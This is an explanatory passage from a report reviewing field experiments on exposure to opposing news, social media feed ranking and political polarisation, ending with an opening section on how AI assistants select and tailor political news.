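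The researchers measured views on ten policy questions, using a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans invited to follow the liberal bot ended up 0.12 points more conservative than those not invited, or about 0.11 standard deviations. A difference that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Democrats moved 0.02 points in the liberal direction, which is indistinguishable from no change.

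Bail and colleagues also report that the effect grew with compliance, from 0.19 points among Republicans who followed the bot throughout to 0.60 points among those who answered every question. This increase follows largely from their method. They attributed the whole 0.12-point difference between the invited and uninvited groups to the compliers, so the estimate rises as the number of compliers falls. Of the 316 invited Republicans in the analysis, 181 followed the bot throughout and 53 answered every question. Dividing 0.12 by 181/316 gives about 0.2, and dividing it by 53/316 gives about 0.7, roughly what the researchers found. The increase is therefore weak evidence that closer reading caused more backlash.

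The result still counts against the hope that exposure alone brings people together, because Republicans moved away from Democrats on policy and Democrats did not move towards them. But the researchers could not establish why. The liberal bot added more politics to people's feeds, as well as more opposing opinion, and it may have shown Republicans more messages from women and ethnic minorities. The researchers also did not survey people again after the month, so nobody knows whether the shift lasted.

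### Opposing news outlets on Facebook

In February and March 2018, Levy (2021), in *Social Media, News Consumption, and Polarization*, recruited 37,494 American Facebook users through advertisements and randomly divided them into three groups. He asked one group to subscribe to up to four liberal outlets, such as the New York Times and MSNBC, and another to subscribe to up to four conservative ones, such as the Wall Street Journal and Fox News. He did not ask the third group to subscribe to any. He paid nobody to subscribe, and after the initial survey Facebook and its users behaved as they normally would.

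According to Levy's later presentation of the results, 48% of people offered outlets from the other side subscribed to at least one, compared with 59% of those offered outlets that matched their own views. Unwillingness to subscribe was therefore only a small obstacle. Among participants who installed a browser extension that recorded their feeds, an offer of opposing outlets added 31 of those outlets' posts to the average feed over two weeks, while an offer of like-minded outlets added 64. Facebook's ranking algorithm explained more of this difference than people's subscription choices did, because it showed fewer posts from opposing outlets even to people who had subscribed to them.

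The posts increased visits to the opposing outlets' websites by 79%, from a low base of 1.7 visits per person over two weeks. People read these articles in addition to their usual news and did not cut back on similar outlets.

About two months after the offer, 17,635 participants answered a second survey. Levy combined five questions about the parties into an index of affective polarisation. People offered opposing outlets scored 0.03 SD lower than people offered like-minded ones, and the estimated effect on those who subscribed was 0.06 SD. On the feeling thermometer, the gap between the two parties was 0.58 degrees smaller, or 0.96 degrees smaller among subscribers. The evidence for the thermometer result is weaker than for the index as a whole.

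These figures compare more news from the other side with more news from one's own side. Comparisons with the group that received no offer suggest that opposing news caused most of the difference, but these comparisons are less reliable because people in that group were more likely to complete the second survey.

Opinions about politics barely changed. Levy asked 20 questions about news topics, including the investigation into Russian interference in the 2016 election and student protests for gun control. Offering people conservative rather than liberal outlets shifted their answers by 0.005 standard deviations, and the margin of error rules out an effect larger than 0.8% of the difference between liberals and conservatives. Levy also checked whether the average hid persuasion in some people and a backlash in others, but he found no opposite reactions among liberals and conservatives.

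People felt warmer towards the other party, and changes in how they felt about their own party contributed little to the result. The largest change was in whether they found it difficult to see things from the parties' points of view. Levy suggests that they learned why opponents held their views without being persuaded. This would explain how hostility could fall without opinions changing, though he could not test it directly.

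The experiment also gives a rough idea of what a balanced feed might achieve. In the control group, 17% of the posts from partisan outlets came from the other side. Levy estimates that each extra percentage point narrows the thermometer gap by about 0.12 degrees, so raising the share to 50% would narrow it by 3.94 degrees, or about 7% of the 56-degree gap that Boxell and colleagues found among Americans in 2020. The estimate assumes that people would stay on Facebook and would react to an imposed balance as they did to a voluntary subscription. The first assumption is doubtful, because people seemed to use Facebook slightly less after being offered opposing outlets.

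The difference in the slant of the news sites people visited shrank over six weeks but was still detectable after twelve. Levy measured attitudes only once after the offer, while the subscriptions were still running, so he could not tell whether warmer feelings would have lasted without them.

### CNN for Fox News viewers

The political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla tested a much larger change in people's media diets. They used data from internet-connected televisions to find households that watched a lot of Fox News and very little CNN or MSNBC, and invited people in them to take paid surveys. According to Picot's interview with the two researchers, *Priority Theme Spotlight*, they asked who would watch CNN for money before they assigned anyone to a group. The experiment therefore compares only people who were willing to do so, and leaves out Fox viewers who would not watch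 CNN for any amount offered.

Of the 763 participants, 304 were paid $15 an hour to watch CNN instead of Fox and the other 459 were not, according to Yale Alumni Magazine's *Changing the channel*. The participants were mostly conservative, were 54 years old on average, and had been watching about 14 hours of Fox a week. From 31 August to 25 September 2020, during an election campaign, the paid group watched an average of 5.8 hours of CNN a week. To be paid, they had to pass quizzes about the programmes, and they answered an average of 12.4 out of 15 questions correctly.

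Three days after the payments ended, the two groups saw current events differently. According to CJR's *On media diets, partisan filtering, and getting uncomfortable* (2022), the CNN viewers were 13 percentage points less likely to expect many more attacks on police by Black Lives Matter activists if Joe Biden won. They were also 11 points less likely to think the president should prioritise containing violent protesters over dealing with the coronavirus.

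Participants who watched CNN rated Donald Trump about 3 degrees lower on the feeling thermometer and were more supportive of voting by mail. But their party loyalties, voting intentions and attitudes to race, climate change and policing stayed the same. *Watching Opposing News Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes*, poliscidata's summary of the version of the study published in 2025, describes the results as learning and moderation on the subjects that CNN covered.

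*When Fox News viewers flip to CNN, their opinions shift too* (Lempinen, 2022) reports that the viewers who switched lost trust in Trump and thought less of Fox, but their views of Biden and CNN did not improve. Levy, by contrast, found that people warmed to the other party. Either change narrows the gap between how people feel about the two sides, but voters who have cooled towards their own leader may still be just as hostile to his opponents.

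Broockman and Kalla attribute the results to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which each network reports the facts that suit its side and leaves out others. During that month Fox said little about the high US infection rate. CNN also filtered its coverage. Kalla said that Fox gave about fifteen times as much attention as CNN did to the Abraham Accords, the agreements between Israel and several Arab states that Trump's government helped to broker.

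This finding is a problem for balance rules, because a channel could give both sides a fair hearing on every subject it discussed and still mislead its audience by its choice of subjects. The fairness doctrine offered little protection against this because it let stations choose which issues to cover.

When Broockman and Kalla surveyed people again two months later, most had stopped watching CNN and their opinions had largely returned to what they had been before they watched it. Kalla concluded that viewers did not want the "hard work" of watching both sides. PolitiFact quotes Broockman as saying that partisan media are powerful partly because their audiences do not want alternatives.

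### Why the results differ

| | Twitter bots | Facebook subscriptions | CNN for Fox viewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people saw | 24 political retweets a day | About 31 extra posts from news outlets in two weeks | 5.8 hours of television a week |
| Payment for exposure | $11, plus up to $18 for weekly surveys | None | $15 an hour |
| Place in their media diet | Added to it | Added to it | Replaced some of Fox News |
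| Policy opinions | Republicans moved right | No clear change | Moderated on some subjects CNN covered |
| Feelings | Not reported | Slightly less hostility to the other party | Slightly cooler towards Trump |
| Persistence | Not measured after the month | New reading habits lasted at least 12 weeks | Largely gone after two months |

Levy's finding that hostility fell is compatible with the finding of Bail and colleagues that Republicans became more conservative, because people can move right on policy while coming to dislike Democrats less. The two studies do conflict over policy opinions, since the Twitter users studied by Bail and colleagues reacted against the other side, while Levy's Facebook users hardly reacted.

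Levy's main explanation is that politicians and activists annoy people more than news reports do. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* points to the same difference between the two experiments. Bail and colleagues also acknowledge that the political elites their bots retweeted are more polarised than ordinary voters, and that some Republicans may have been reacting against elites in general. In Anna and Ben's terms, a news report might have a likelihood ratio a little above 1 for an opponent, while a politician's attack might have a ratio below 1.

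However, strongly partisan material does not always provoke people. For *Exposure to Extremely Partisan News from the Other Political Side*, Casas, Menchen-Trevino and Wojcieszak (2022) chose outlets they thought most likely to cause a backlash. They paid liberals to read political articles on Breitbart and two other sites on the far right of American media, and conservatives to read Mother Jones and two other sites on the far left. Participants read one article every other day for twelve days and wrote down their reactions. Browsing records show that they spent an average of two minutes and 40 seconds on each article, compared with 40 seconds on an ordinary visit to a news site.

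Neither side's policy views became more extreme, and participants felt no colder towards the other party. They did become slightly more negative about people who disagreed with them on particular issues such as immigration. But Casas and colleagues tested so many outcomes that a few such results could easily arise by chance, and the effects disappeared when the researchers corrected for this. On five of the six sites, more than half of the written reactions were neutral or positive. One Democrat wrote that an article on Trump's policies had given them "a new grain of respect" for him.

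These participants chose which articles to read, and they read only six. Republicans who followed the liberal bot could not choose its messages and received about 700 in a month. A large volume of unwanted political messages may be more irritating than a few articles people choose themselves, but this is a guess, because none of these experiments varied volume and choice separately.

Payment matters because it recruits people who would otherwise avoid the material. A conservative who cannot stand MSNBC could simply decline Levy's offer to subscribe, but $11 might persuade the same person to follow a liberal bot. Levy thinks such people could account for the backlash on Twitter. Payment cannot be the whole explanation, though, because Broockman and Kalla paid far more, Casas and colleagues also paid people to read opposing sites, and neither study found a backlash.

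The CNN experiment probably changed so many beliefs partly because the paid viewers watched less Fox as well as more CNN. Broockman and Kalla argue that constantly watching a favourite network keeps renewing partisan beliefs. Their design cannot separate the effect of watching CNN from the effect of missing Fox. If missing Fox caused most of the change, adding an opposing programme to a partisan station's schedule would achieve much less than the experiment suggests, because regular listeners would still hear their usual host.

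*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) also reports an experiment during the 2024 election campaign, in which polarisation was lower among users whose feeds were altered to include extra news from ideologically diverse sources.

### How large the effects are and how long they last

Researchers have tried many ways to reduce hostility between the parties, including showing people opposing news, correcting their false beliefs about their opponents, and reminding them of what they have in common. *Why Depolarization is Hard* (Holliday, Lelkes and Westwood, 2025) combined the results of 77 treatments from 25 published studies. On average, the treatments reduced animosity by 5.4 points on a 101-point scale.

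The review's 5.4-point change is about nine times Levy's 0.58 degrees, but the two figures measure different things. Most of the treatments in the review were brief and given once, and participants often answered the survey soon afterwards. Holliday and colleagues found that the effects decayed within two weeks. Levy's participants answered his survey two months after his offer, having seen thousands of other posts in the meantime. A large immediate change may have less lasting effect than a smaller one sustained by continued exposure.

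Holliday and colleagues also ran two large experiments of their own, including a test of whether several treatments in one sitting worked better than one. They concluded that such treatments are useful for studying the psychology of polarisation but "are not, on their own, a scalable solution" (quoted in Keskintürk, 2025, *Experiments Can’t Reduce Partisan Animosity*).

One advantage of a balance rule over these treatments is that exposure would continue for as long as people kept watching. Levy's result suggests that continuing exposure can sustain a small effect. But viewers would not be paid by the hour to watch, and they could quickly undo the change by switching channels, as Broockman and Kalla's participants did when they returned to Fox.

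Conversation seems to work better than news or brief treatments. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Research Shows There Are No Easy Fixes to Political Hatred*, Holliday and colleagues consider genuine dialogue the most effective tool, though it is hard to provide on a large scale. *Cross-partisan discussions reduced political polarization between UK voters* reports an experiment in which talking to a supporter of another party raised sympathy for that party's supporters by 1.19 points on an 11-point scale. The effect was smaller when the pair disagreed. Viewers of a broadcast debate see plenty of disagreement but cannot talk to the other side, so these results give little reason for optimism about balanced programmes.

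### How common is backlash?

Even a modest tendency to recoil from opposing views could reverse the effect of a balance rule. *Radicalization Kinetics under Algorithmic Exposure in a Stochastic Multiplex Model* (Araújo, 2026) illustrates this with a computer simulation. When simulated people move towards opinions close to their own and ignore more distant ones, a neutral feed, which selects posts regardless of opinion, brings them together, while a feed of like-minded posts keeps them apart. If they also recoil from very distant opinions, the neutral feed pushes them to the extremes and the like-minded feed polarises them most slowly. The simulation cannot show whether real people recoil in this way, and Araújo describes the evidence that they do as mixed.

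Psychologists had reasons to expect a backlash. People often argue silently against a message that conflicts with their views, and rehearsing their own case may make them more certain of it. Some earlier experiments found this effect. In one that Casas and colleagues describe, people with strong opinions became more extreme after watching Fox News or MSNBC clips that opposed their views. Other early evidence came from attempts to correct false beliefs, such as the belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction in 2003. But Bail and colleagues acknowledged in 2018 that two newer studies had failed to reproduce the backlash to such corrections.

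Later experiments with political arguments and news have also mostly failed to find a backlash. Casas and colleagues cite three experiments by Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock in which people read information that went against their views on contentious issues. None produced a backlash, and Guess and Coppock concluded that backlash is "the exception, not the rule". In a field experiment, Guess and other colleagues asked people to make Fox News or HuffPost their browser's homepage for a month, follow it on Facebook and subscribe to its newsletters. This did not polarise them either.

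The five field experiments tested Twitter bots, Facebook subscriptions, CNN for Fox viewers, extreme news sites and browser homepages. Only the Twitter bot experiment found a backlash, and only among Republicans. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a much larger change to Facebook's own feed, which also increased cross-cutting exposure but had no measurable effect on polarisation.

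None of the later experiments repeated the Twitter design exactly, so they do not show that the original result was a fluke. Some could also have missed a backlash of the same size. Casas and colleagues had a final sample of only 784 people, which would make an effect of 0.11 SD confined to Republicans hard to detect. Levy's sample was large enough to detect very small effects, but his participants could ignore the offer, and those most likely to react against opposing news may have ignored it.

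A backlash therefore seems possible for some people under some conditions, particularly when they keep receiving messages from opposing politicians without having chosen to. It does not appear to be the usual response to news from the other side. If a balance rule failed to reduce polarisation, the more likely reason would be that partisans switched channel, or kept watching and barely changed their views.

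## What happens when a personalised feed is changed

Levy's Facebook experiment did not change the platform's ranking, which did more than people's own choices to keep opposing outlets out of view. Other researchers have changed what the feed shows by making it less one-sided, putting posts in chronological order, moving hostile posts out of sight and adding news that users had not asked for.

### How ranking works

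When someone opens Facebook or X (formerly Twitter), the platform's software gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It predicts how likely this user is to click on each one, like it, reply to it or share it. It then multiplies each prediction by a weight that the company has chosen, adds up the results and shows the posts in order of their scores. With only two kinds of engagement, the formula would be:

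score = (click weight × chance of a click) + (reply weight × chance of a reply)

Suppose either of two posts could appear at the top of a user's feed. One is a neutral report on the town budget and the other insults people who vote for the opposing party. The click weight is 1, and all the figures are invented.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Score if reply weight is 1 | Score if reply weight is 5 |
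|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget report | 10% | 1% | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Insult | 6% | 3% | 0.09 | 0.21 |

The feed ranks the budget report first when a reply counts as much as a click, and the insult first when a reply counts five times as much. The insult moves to the top once someone at the company decides that a reply is worth more than twice as much as a click, even if nobody there wants more hostility or has read either post.

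Users' clicks, likes and shares also affect the lists that later users see. D'Ignazi, Fraxanet and colleagues (2026) built a simple model of this feedback in *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization*. A click adds 1 point to an article's popularity, and a click followed by a like or a share adds 1 + η points. At their highest setting, η = 100, a reader who likes or shares an article adds as much to its popularity as 101 readers who only click. A second setting, λ, controls personalisation. Left, centre and right readers each have their own list, and a reader's click adds 1 − λ times as much to the other groups' lists as to her own group's. At λ = 0 everyone sees the same list, and at λ = 1 each group's list depends only on what its own members do.

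People with extreme views like and share more than moderates. A high η therefore ranks the articles they prefer higher, and moderates on the same side then click on those articles because of their position at the top. In simulations, and in an experiment that turned both settings up together, people read more extreme articles and the two sides' reading moved further apart. D'Ignazi and colleagues measured what people clicked on, but did not test whether the reading changed their opinions.

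If a radio station airs a reply to a partisan host at four o'clock, anyone listening at four hears it, and a regulator can record the station and check. A personalised feed ranks posts separately for each user. The reply could be among the candidate posts for every user and still rank 300th for most of those who saw the original attack, so they would never scroll down to it. A new ranking weight also reorders everyone's feed at once, differently for each user.

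### The 2020 experiments on Facebook and Instagram

During the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to change the feeds of consenting users. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues first measured how one-sided American feeds were. Like-minded friends, pages and groups supplied 50.4% of what the median user saw, and sources on the other side supplied 14.7%. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their feed from like-minded sources. Politics made up only 6.9% of the median feed.

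The experiment ran from 24 September to 23 December and had 23,377 participants. For about half of them, Facebook moved everything from like-minded sources down the feed, including non-political posts such as family photographs. Like-minded sources then supplied 36.2% of what these users saw, compared with 53.7% in the control group. The share from opposing sources was only modestly higher, at 27.9% compared with 20.7%. Sources with no clear leaning filled more of the gap than opposing sources did.

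After the election, the two groups did not differ measurably on affective polarisation, extremity of views or any of six other attitudes. Nyhan and colleagues could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations (SD) or more. That is four times the effect Levy found, so the study could have missed a small effect on most of these attitudes. But for affective polarisation, they calculated that their sample could detect a difference as small as 0.019 SD.

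The treatment greatly increased the share of posts from opposing sources but added few political posts. A typical control participant saw 267 posts a day, about 55 of them from opposing sources. A typical treated participant saw 255, about 71 of them from opposing sources. If 7% of the 16 extra posts from opposing sources concerned politics, the treatment added about one political post from an opposing source a day. Treated users also offset a little of the change, because they were more likely to like, share or comment on the like-minded posts they still saw.

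The second experiment replaced the ranking with a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. The samples were 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users (Princeton SPIA, 2023). *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports that people switched to the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw fewer uncivil posts and more posts from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. The switch had no detectable effect on polarisation or political attitudes.

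Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies of Facebook's and Instagram's Roles in the US 2020 Election?* argues that a chronological feed is not a reasonable alternative to a ranked one, because platforms built up their stock of posts assuming that software would sort it. Without sorting, a user sees every post from every group she has joined, and the most prolific posters crowd out everyone else. Switching users to a chronological feed therefore changed several things at once, some of which might reduce polarisation and others increase it. A null result could mean that ranking does not affect polarisation or that these changes cancelled out.

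Both experiments also changed the feeds of only a tiny share of users. If Facebook reweighted every feed, politicians and publishers would notice which posts now did well and write more of them. An experiment on individual users cannot detect that. It also cannot undo any effects that years of using the algorithm had already had on participants. Later work has developed this second objection furthest.

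### Switching X's algorithm on

In the summer of 2023, X users could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. This let Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) run the experiment in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one feed or the other and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed beforehand and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment shows the effects of switching in either direction.

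Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one changed none of the political attitudes measured, just as on Facebook, but switching the other way moved people to the right on several current issues. Among the roughly 1,200 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. They were 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, and they gave more priority to issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. On an index of all these attitudes, the shift was 0.12 SD. A combined measure of party loyalty and affective polarisation moved by only 0.004 SD, indistinguishable from zero.

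Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts people followed. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. The algorithmic feed also had more posts from political activists and fewer from news outlets, which made up 11.3% of it, compared with 26.7% of the chronological feed. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would have stayed in their feeds if they had switched back. The researchers found that these users' chronological feeds would now contain 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. If Facebook's algorithm had worked the same way, turning it off in 2020 would have come too late to show its influence.

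Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that people on the chronological feed, who had deliberately rejected X's default setting, react differently to an algorithm. Reweighting the sample to match the two groups on age, race, education and other characteristics did not remove the asymmetry, but the groups could still differ in ways that nobody measured.

The shift in opinions is persuasion, but it could also have widened the gap between the parties on policy. When Gauthier and colleagues split the sample by party, Republicans and independents had shifted, while Democrats hardly changed. If Republicans moved right and Democrats did not move, ideological polarisation rose even though neither group liked the other any less. The sample is too small for the results by party to be reliable, and the overall result depends on what one company's algorithm favoured in 2023.

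### Moving hostile posts up and down

A browser extension can change one aspect of a feed's order, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes the whole order. The extension intercepts the feed and reorders it before it appears on the user's screen. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) used one on X to test the effect of hostile political posts in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, which was published in Science in 2025.

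A large language model checked each political post for eight features, including animosity towards the other party, support for political violence, opposition to bipartisanship and biased judgement of facts. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment began.

In July and August 2024, 1,256 people completed one of two parallel experiments. Participants used an unaltered feed for three days. For the next week, the extension moved hostile posts far down the treatment group's feeds in the first experiment and added hostile posts to them in the second. Compared with their control groups, the first treatment group saw 91% fewer hostile posts and the second saw 23% more. Nearly three-quarters of participants said afterwards that they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

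The day after the experiment ended, people who had been shown fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer, and those shown more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the first result and from 0.17 to 4.79 for the second, but it is reassuring that opposite treatments had opposite effects. In surveys placed inside the feed, anger also fell by about 5 points out of 100 with fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 with more, but this effect had faded by the final survey.

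Piccardi and colleagues report ratings of the other party only, so their figures do not show changes in the gap between ratings of the two parties. They compare the improvement with about three years of rising hostility in the United States, but they measured it after one week and did not check whether it lasted. They also included only people who used X on a computer and whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those screened.

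Their data complicate the example of the budget report and the insult. Political posts attracted more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts attracted no more than moderate ones. Removing hostile posts had no significant effect on how often people visited X or how much they liked and shared. If that holds more widely, a platform would lose little by ranking hostile posts lower.

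### Five rankings on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge extended this method to Facebook, Reddit and X together. Stray and colleagues invited researchers to propose better ranking algorithms, and a panel of judges chose three. The organisers added two of their own, built on software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that also provided some of the funding. Between September 2024 and February 2025, 9,386 people used a browser extension that reordered their feeds with one of the five algorithms, except in a control group of about 2,700, whose feeds kept their original order.

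The main outcome was an index of affective polarisation, which combined thermometer ratings of each party's voters with questions about how comfortable people were having friends from each party. A second index covered users' experience of the platforms, such as whether they had learned something useful or seen something "bad for the world". The table gives results in standard deviations (SD). A negative number means less polarisation on the first index and a worse experience on the second, and an asterisk marks a result that would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

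| Ranker | What it did to the feed | Polarisation | Experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, threats and moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* |
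| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest supporters of both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 news outlets of varied leanings | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

Together, the rankers narrowed the thermometer gap between the parties by about 1.5 points, from an average of roughly 40. This evidence is weaker than that for the index, because the margin of error just includes zero. People seemed to become slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, but neither change is statistically clear by itself. Stray and colleagues equate 1.5 points with two and a half years of rising polarisation, using an average rise of 0.6 points a year over four decades. At the faster pace that Boxell and colleagues found after 2000, 1.5 points would equal about a year and a half.

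The pooled result does not show that every ranker worked. Challenging Stereotypes drew on Glaeser and Sunstein's idea of the surprising validator. It favoured posts showing, for example, a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration, or Texas producing more solar energy than California. Its estimated effect is less than half that of Add News, and the true effect could be zero. But the margins of error for all five rankers overlap heavily, so the table is a poor guide to which is best.

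Testing five rankers also raises the chance of a false positive. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, there would still be a 23% chance that at least one would pass the usual 5% threshold. A strict correction would require each ranker to pass a 1% threshold, and neither of the two successful ones did. The pooled test avoids this problem because the researchers committed to it in advance, but it examined one of about ten main outcomes. Well-being, empathy towards the other party, news knowledge and support for political violence showed no clear change, while trust in other people rose slightly.

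Many people dropped out. More than 250,000 started the screening survey and 17,095 installed the extension, but only 9,386 kept it for a week and met the other conditions for inclusion. Of these, 3,739 answered the final survey in January 2025. The dropout rate was similar with and without a new ranker, so the losses probably did not distort the comparison between groups. However, the results describe unusually patient people, who let outside software rearrange their feeds for months in return for a few dollars.

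The extension worked only on computers, so participants' feeds on their phones did not change. Half of them said they spent more than an hour and a half a day on social media, but the extension recorded an average of about eight and a half minutes a day across the three platforms. Stray and colleagues argue that a platform applying these rankers to everyone, on every device, would reduce polarisation further, partly because writers and politicians would adapt to the new incentives. That is plausible but untested. More exposure to the rankers would also mean more of whatever made users report a worse experience, and outside an experiment they could leave for a platform that had not changed.

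### Adding news to the feed

Of the five rankers, Add News comes closest to a balance rule for feeds. Its designers chose 95 outlets that two rating services, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, both rated highly reliable. They drew a quarter of the posts from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones. The ranker then inserted posts on subjects like those already in a user's feed, up to 15% of the posts the user saw in a day, without deleting anything.

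Adding news in this way resembles the fairness doctrine's duty to cover public issues more than its duty to air contrasting views. The ranker used a balanced pool of outlets, but it did not detect one-sided posts and add opposing views, and its matching step did not ensure that each user's added news was balanced. Someone whose feed was full of posts about border security could have received most of her added news from outlets on the right, if they covered the subject most.

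Polarisation fell by 0.044 SD, slightly more than in Levy's experiment, where people had chosen to subscribe to opposing outlets. The similarity suggests that news can have this effect even when people haven't asked for it. But if people spent as long on each news post as on other posts, they saw little more than a minute of news a day (15% of eight and a half minutes). Add News also ran for less than the project's six months. It started on X and Reddit on 5 October and on Facebook on 21 October, about a week before the pre-election survey, so it ran for at most fifteen weeks before the final survey ended. An effect from so little news is either encouraging or a reason to repeat the experiment.

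People who saw the extra news did not get better at telling true headlines from false ones. In each survey they judged five recent political headlines, some of which the researchers had altered. The test may have been too narrow, because the ranker matched news to each user's interests, while the headlines came from the top national stories. But if people did not learn more about events, it is unclear why their feelings changed. Levy thought his participants had come to understand their opponents' point of view. Stray and colleagues' empathy measure included almost the same question about seeing things from the other party's point of view, and Add News did not improve the result.

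Add News also had the largest negative effect on users' experience, at 0.068 SD. Stray and colleagues say they do not know why, but point out that bad news can put people in a bad mood. Users' total time on the three platforms hardly changed, though it fell on Facebook and may have risen slightly on X.

### Hostility or one-sidedness?

Balance rules are based on the assumption that one-sidedness is the problem. The 2020 experiment on like-minded sources tested that assumption most directly. It cut like-minded content by a third, but uncivil posts fell only from 3.15% to 2.81% of the feed, and polarisation did not change. Piccardi and colleagues nearly eliminated hostile posts without trying to balance the two sides, and people felt warmer towards the other party. Two arms of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge fit the same pattern. Moving constructive posts up had no clear effect, but moving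 them up and hostile posts down did, though the difference between the two arms could be due to chance.

Other results fit less well. Facebook's chronological feed reduced uncivil content without reducing polarisation, though it also showed users more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones meant to appeal to both parties. This should have made feeds less hostile and less one-sided, but Diverse Approval had the smallest estimated effect of the five.

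Add News diluted hostile posts without removing any. If a tenth of a feed is hostile and news then fills 15% of the space, the hostile share falls to 8.5%, a reduction of 15%. Piccardi and colleagues found that a 91% reduction raised warmth by 2.1 degrees. If the effect is proportional, dilution alone would raise it by about a third of a degree. Add News probably did more than that, so the news itself seems to have helped, either because some of it came from the other side or because it was calmer than the posts around it.

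The experiments that increased exposure do not separate the two explanations either. When Piccardi and colleagues added hostile posts, they chose ones that matched the user's own politics, so the feeds became both more hostile and more one-sided. The evidence points more towards hostility, because the study that changed it most directly found effects in both directions. If that is right, a feed that gave each party's attacks equal space might not reduce polarisation at all.

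A cleaner test would add the same number of political posts to four groups' feeds: civil posts from the user's own side, hostile posts from that side, civil posts from the other side and hostile posts from the other side. If hostility is what matters, the two groups shown civil posts should both end up warmer towards the other party than either group shown hostile posts.

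## How AI assistants select political news and adapt it to the user

A personalised feed ranks posts that other people wrote, whereas an AI assistant writes its own account of the news. Usually only one person sees that account. Many assistants also keep notes on their users. An assistant could therefore give everyone much the same moderate account of a political dispute or give each side the account it wants to hear, and researchers have found signs of both.

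### Who asks assistants about politics

The Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at the University of Oxford, surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets (*Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news*, 2026). About 10% used AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% in 2025, but only 1% called AI their main source of news. Much of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe. Press Gazette reports that the use of chatbots for news is not rising in Britain or the United States. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites a September 2026 survey in which 11% of registered American voters said they used chatbots for election information.

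Use was highest among the youngest adults, at 17%, and among people at the political extremes, at 16% on the far left and 15% on the far right. The Reuters Institute attributes the higher use at the extremes to greater interest in news there. Assistants therefore seem to reach few of the people who prefer entertainment to news, the group whose views changed most in the television experiments.

Among people who used chatbots for news, 42% asked follow-up questions, 35% asked for the latest news, 34% for summaries and 33% whether a source was reliable. Across 27 markets, 9% of people used chatbots for news, but only 4% said they always or often clicked through to the underlying articles.

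*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (Zu, 2026) found political content in 3.9% of 4.30 million public conversations with AI assistants from 2023 to 2025, using a definition broad enough to include a question about a benefits form. Of the political messages, 64.7% sought information or an explanation, 13.0% asked for help with writing, and 11.8% asked the assistant to summarise, translate or process a document in some other way. Only 9.4% expressed an opinion or made an argument.

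These conversations are not a representative sample. Two of Zu's three collections come from free public websites whose users agreed to the release of their chats. The third contains conversations that people chose to share, and 18.7% of those were political, compared with 3.3% and 3.9% in the other two. The overall figure of 3.9% therefore depends on how many conversations came from each collection.

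Few users stated their political views. In the largest collection, they did so in only 8.2% of political conversations. In the rest, an assistant could adapt to the user's politics only by inferring them or drawing on earlier conversations. But after the Associated Press declared Donald Trump the winner of the 2024 election, American users' political messages became more opinionated, more emotional and more extreme, while those from other countries did not.

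### From question to answer

When someone asks about the news, an assistant with web access turns the question into search queries, opens some of the results, picks sources and writes a summary that stresses some points over others. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), assistants with a memory feature usually add their stored notes about the user to the text the model processes at the start of a conversation. The notes could influence every later step.

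The wording of a question can tilt the answer before the assistant searches for anything. A user who asks how the other party will steal the midterms will probably prompt a different search from one who asks how officials count votes. The language of the question also affects the answer. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, cites a study in which Google's chatbot refused 90% of questions about Vladimir Putin when asked in Russian but only 19% when asked in English.

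The search results limit what the assistant can cite. To build a realistic test, Hagar collected articles that real systems had cited in answers to five questions about the 2026 midterms, then sorted them using AllSides' ratings of outlets' political leanings. Three of the questions had too few right-leaning articles to make a balanced set, so Hagar had to look elsewhere for more. Users who asked those questions probably saw few right-leaning sources, although five questions are too few to establish a general pattern.

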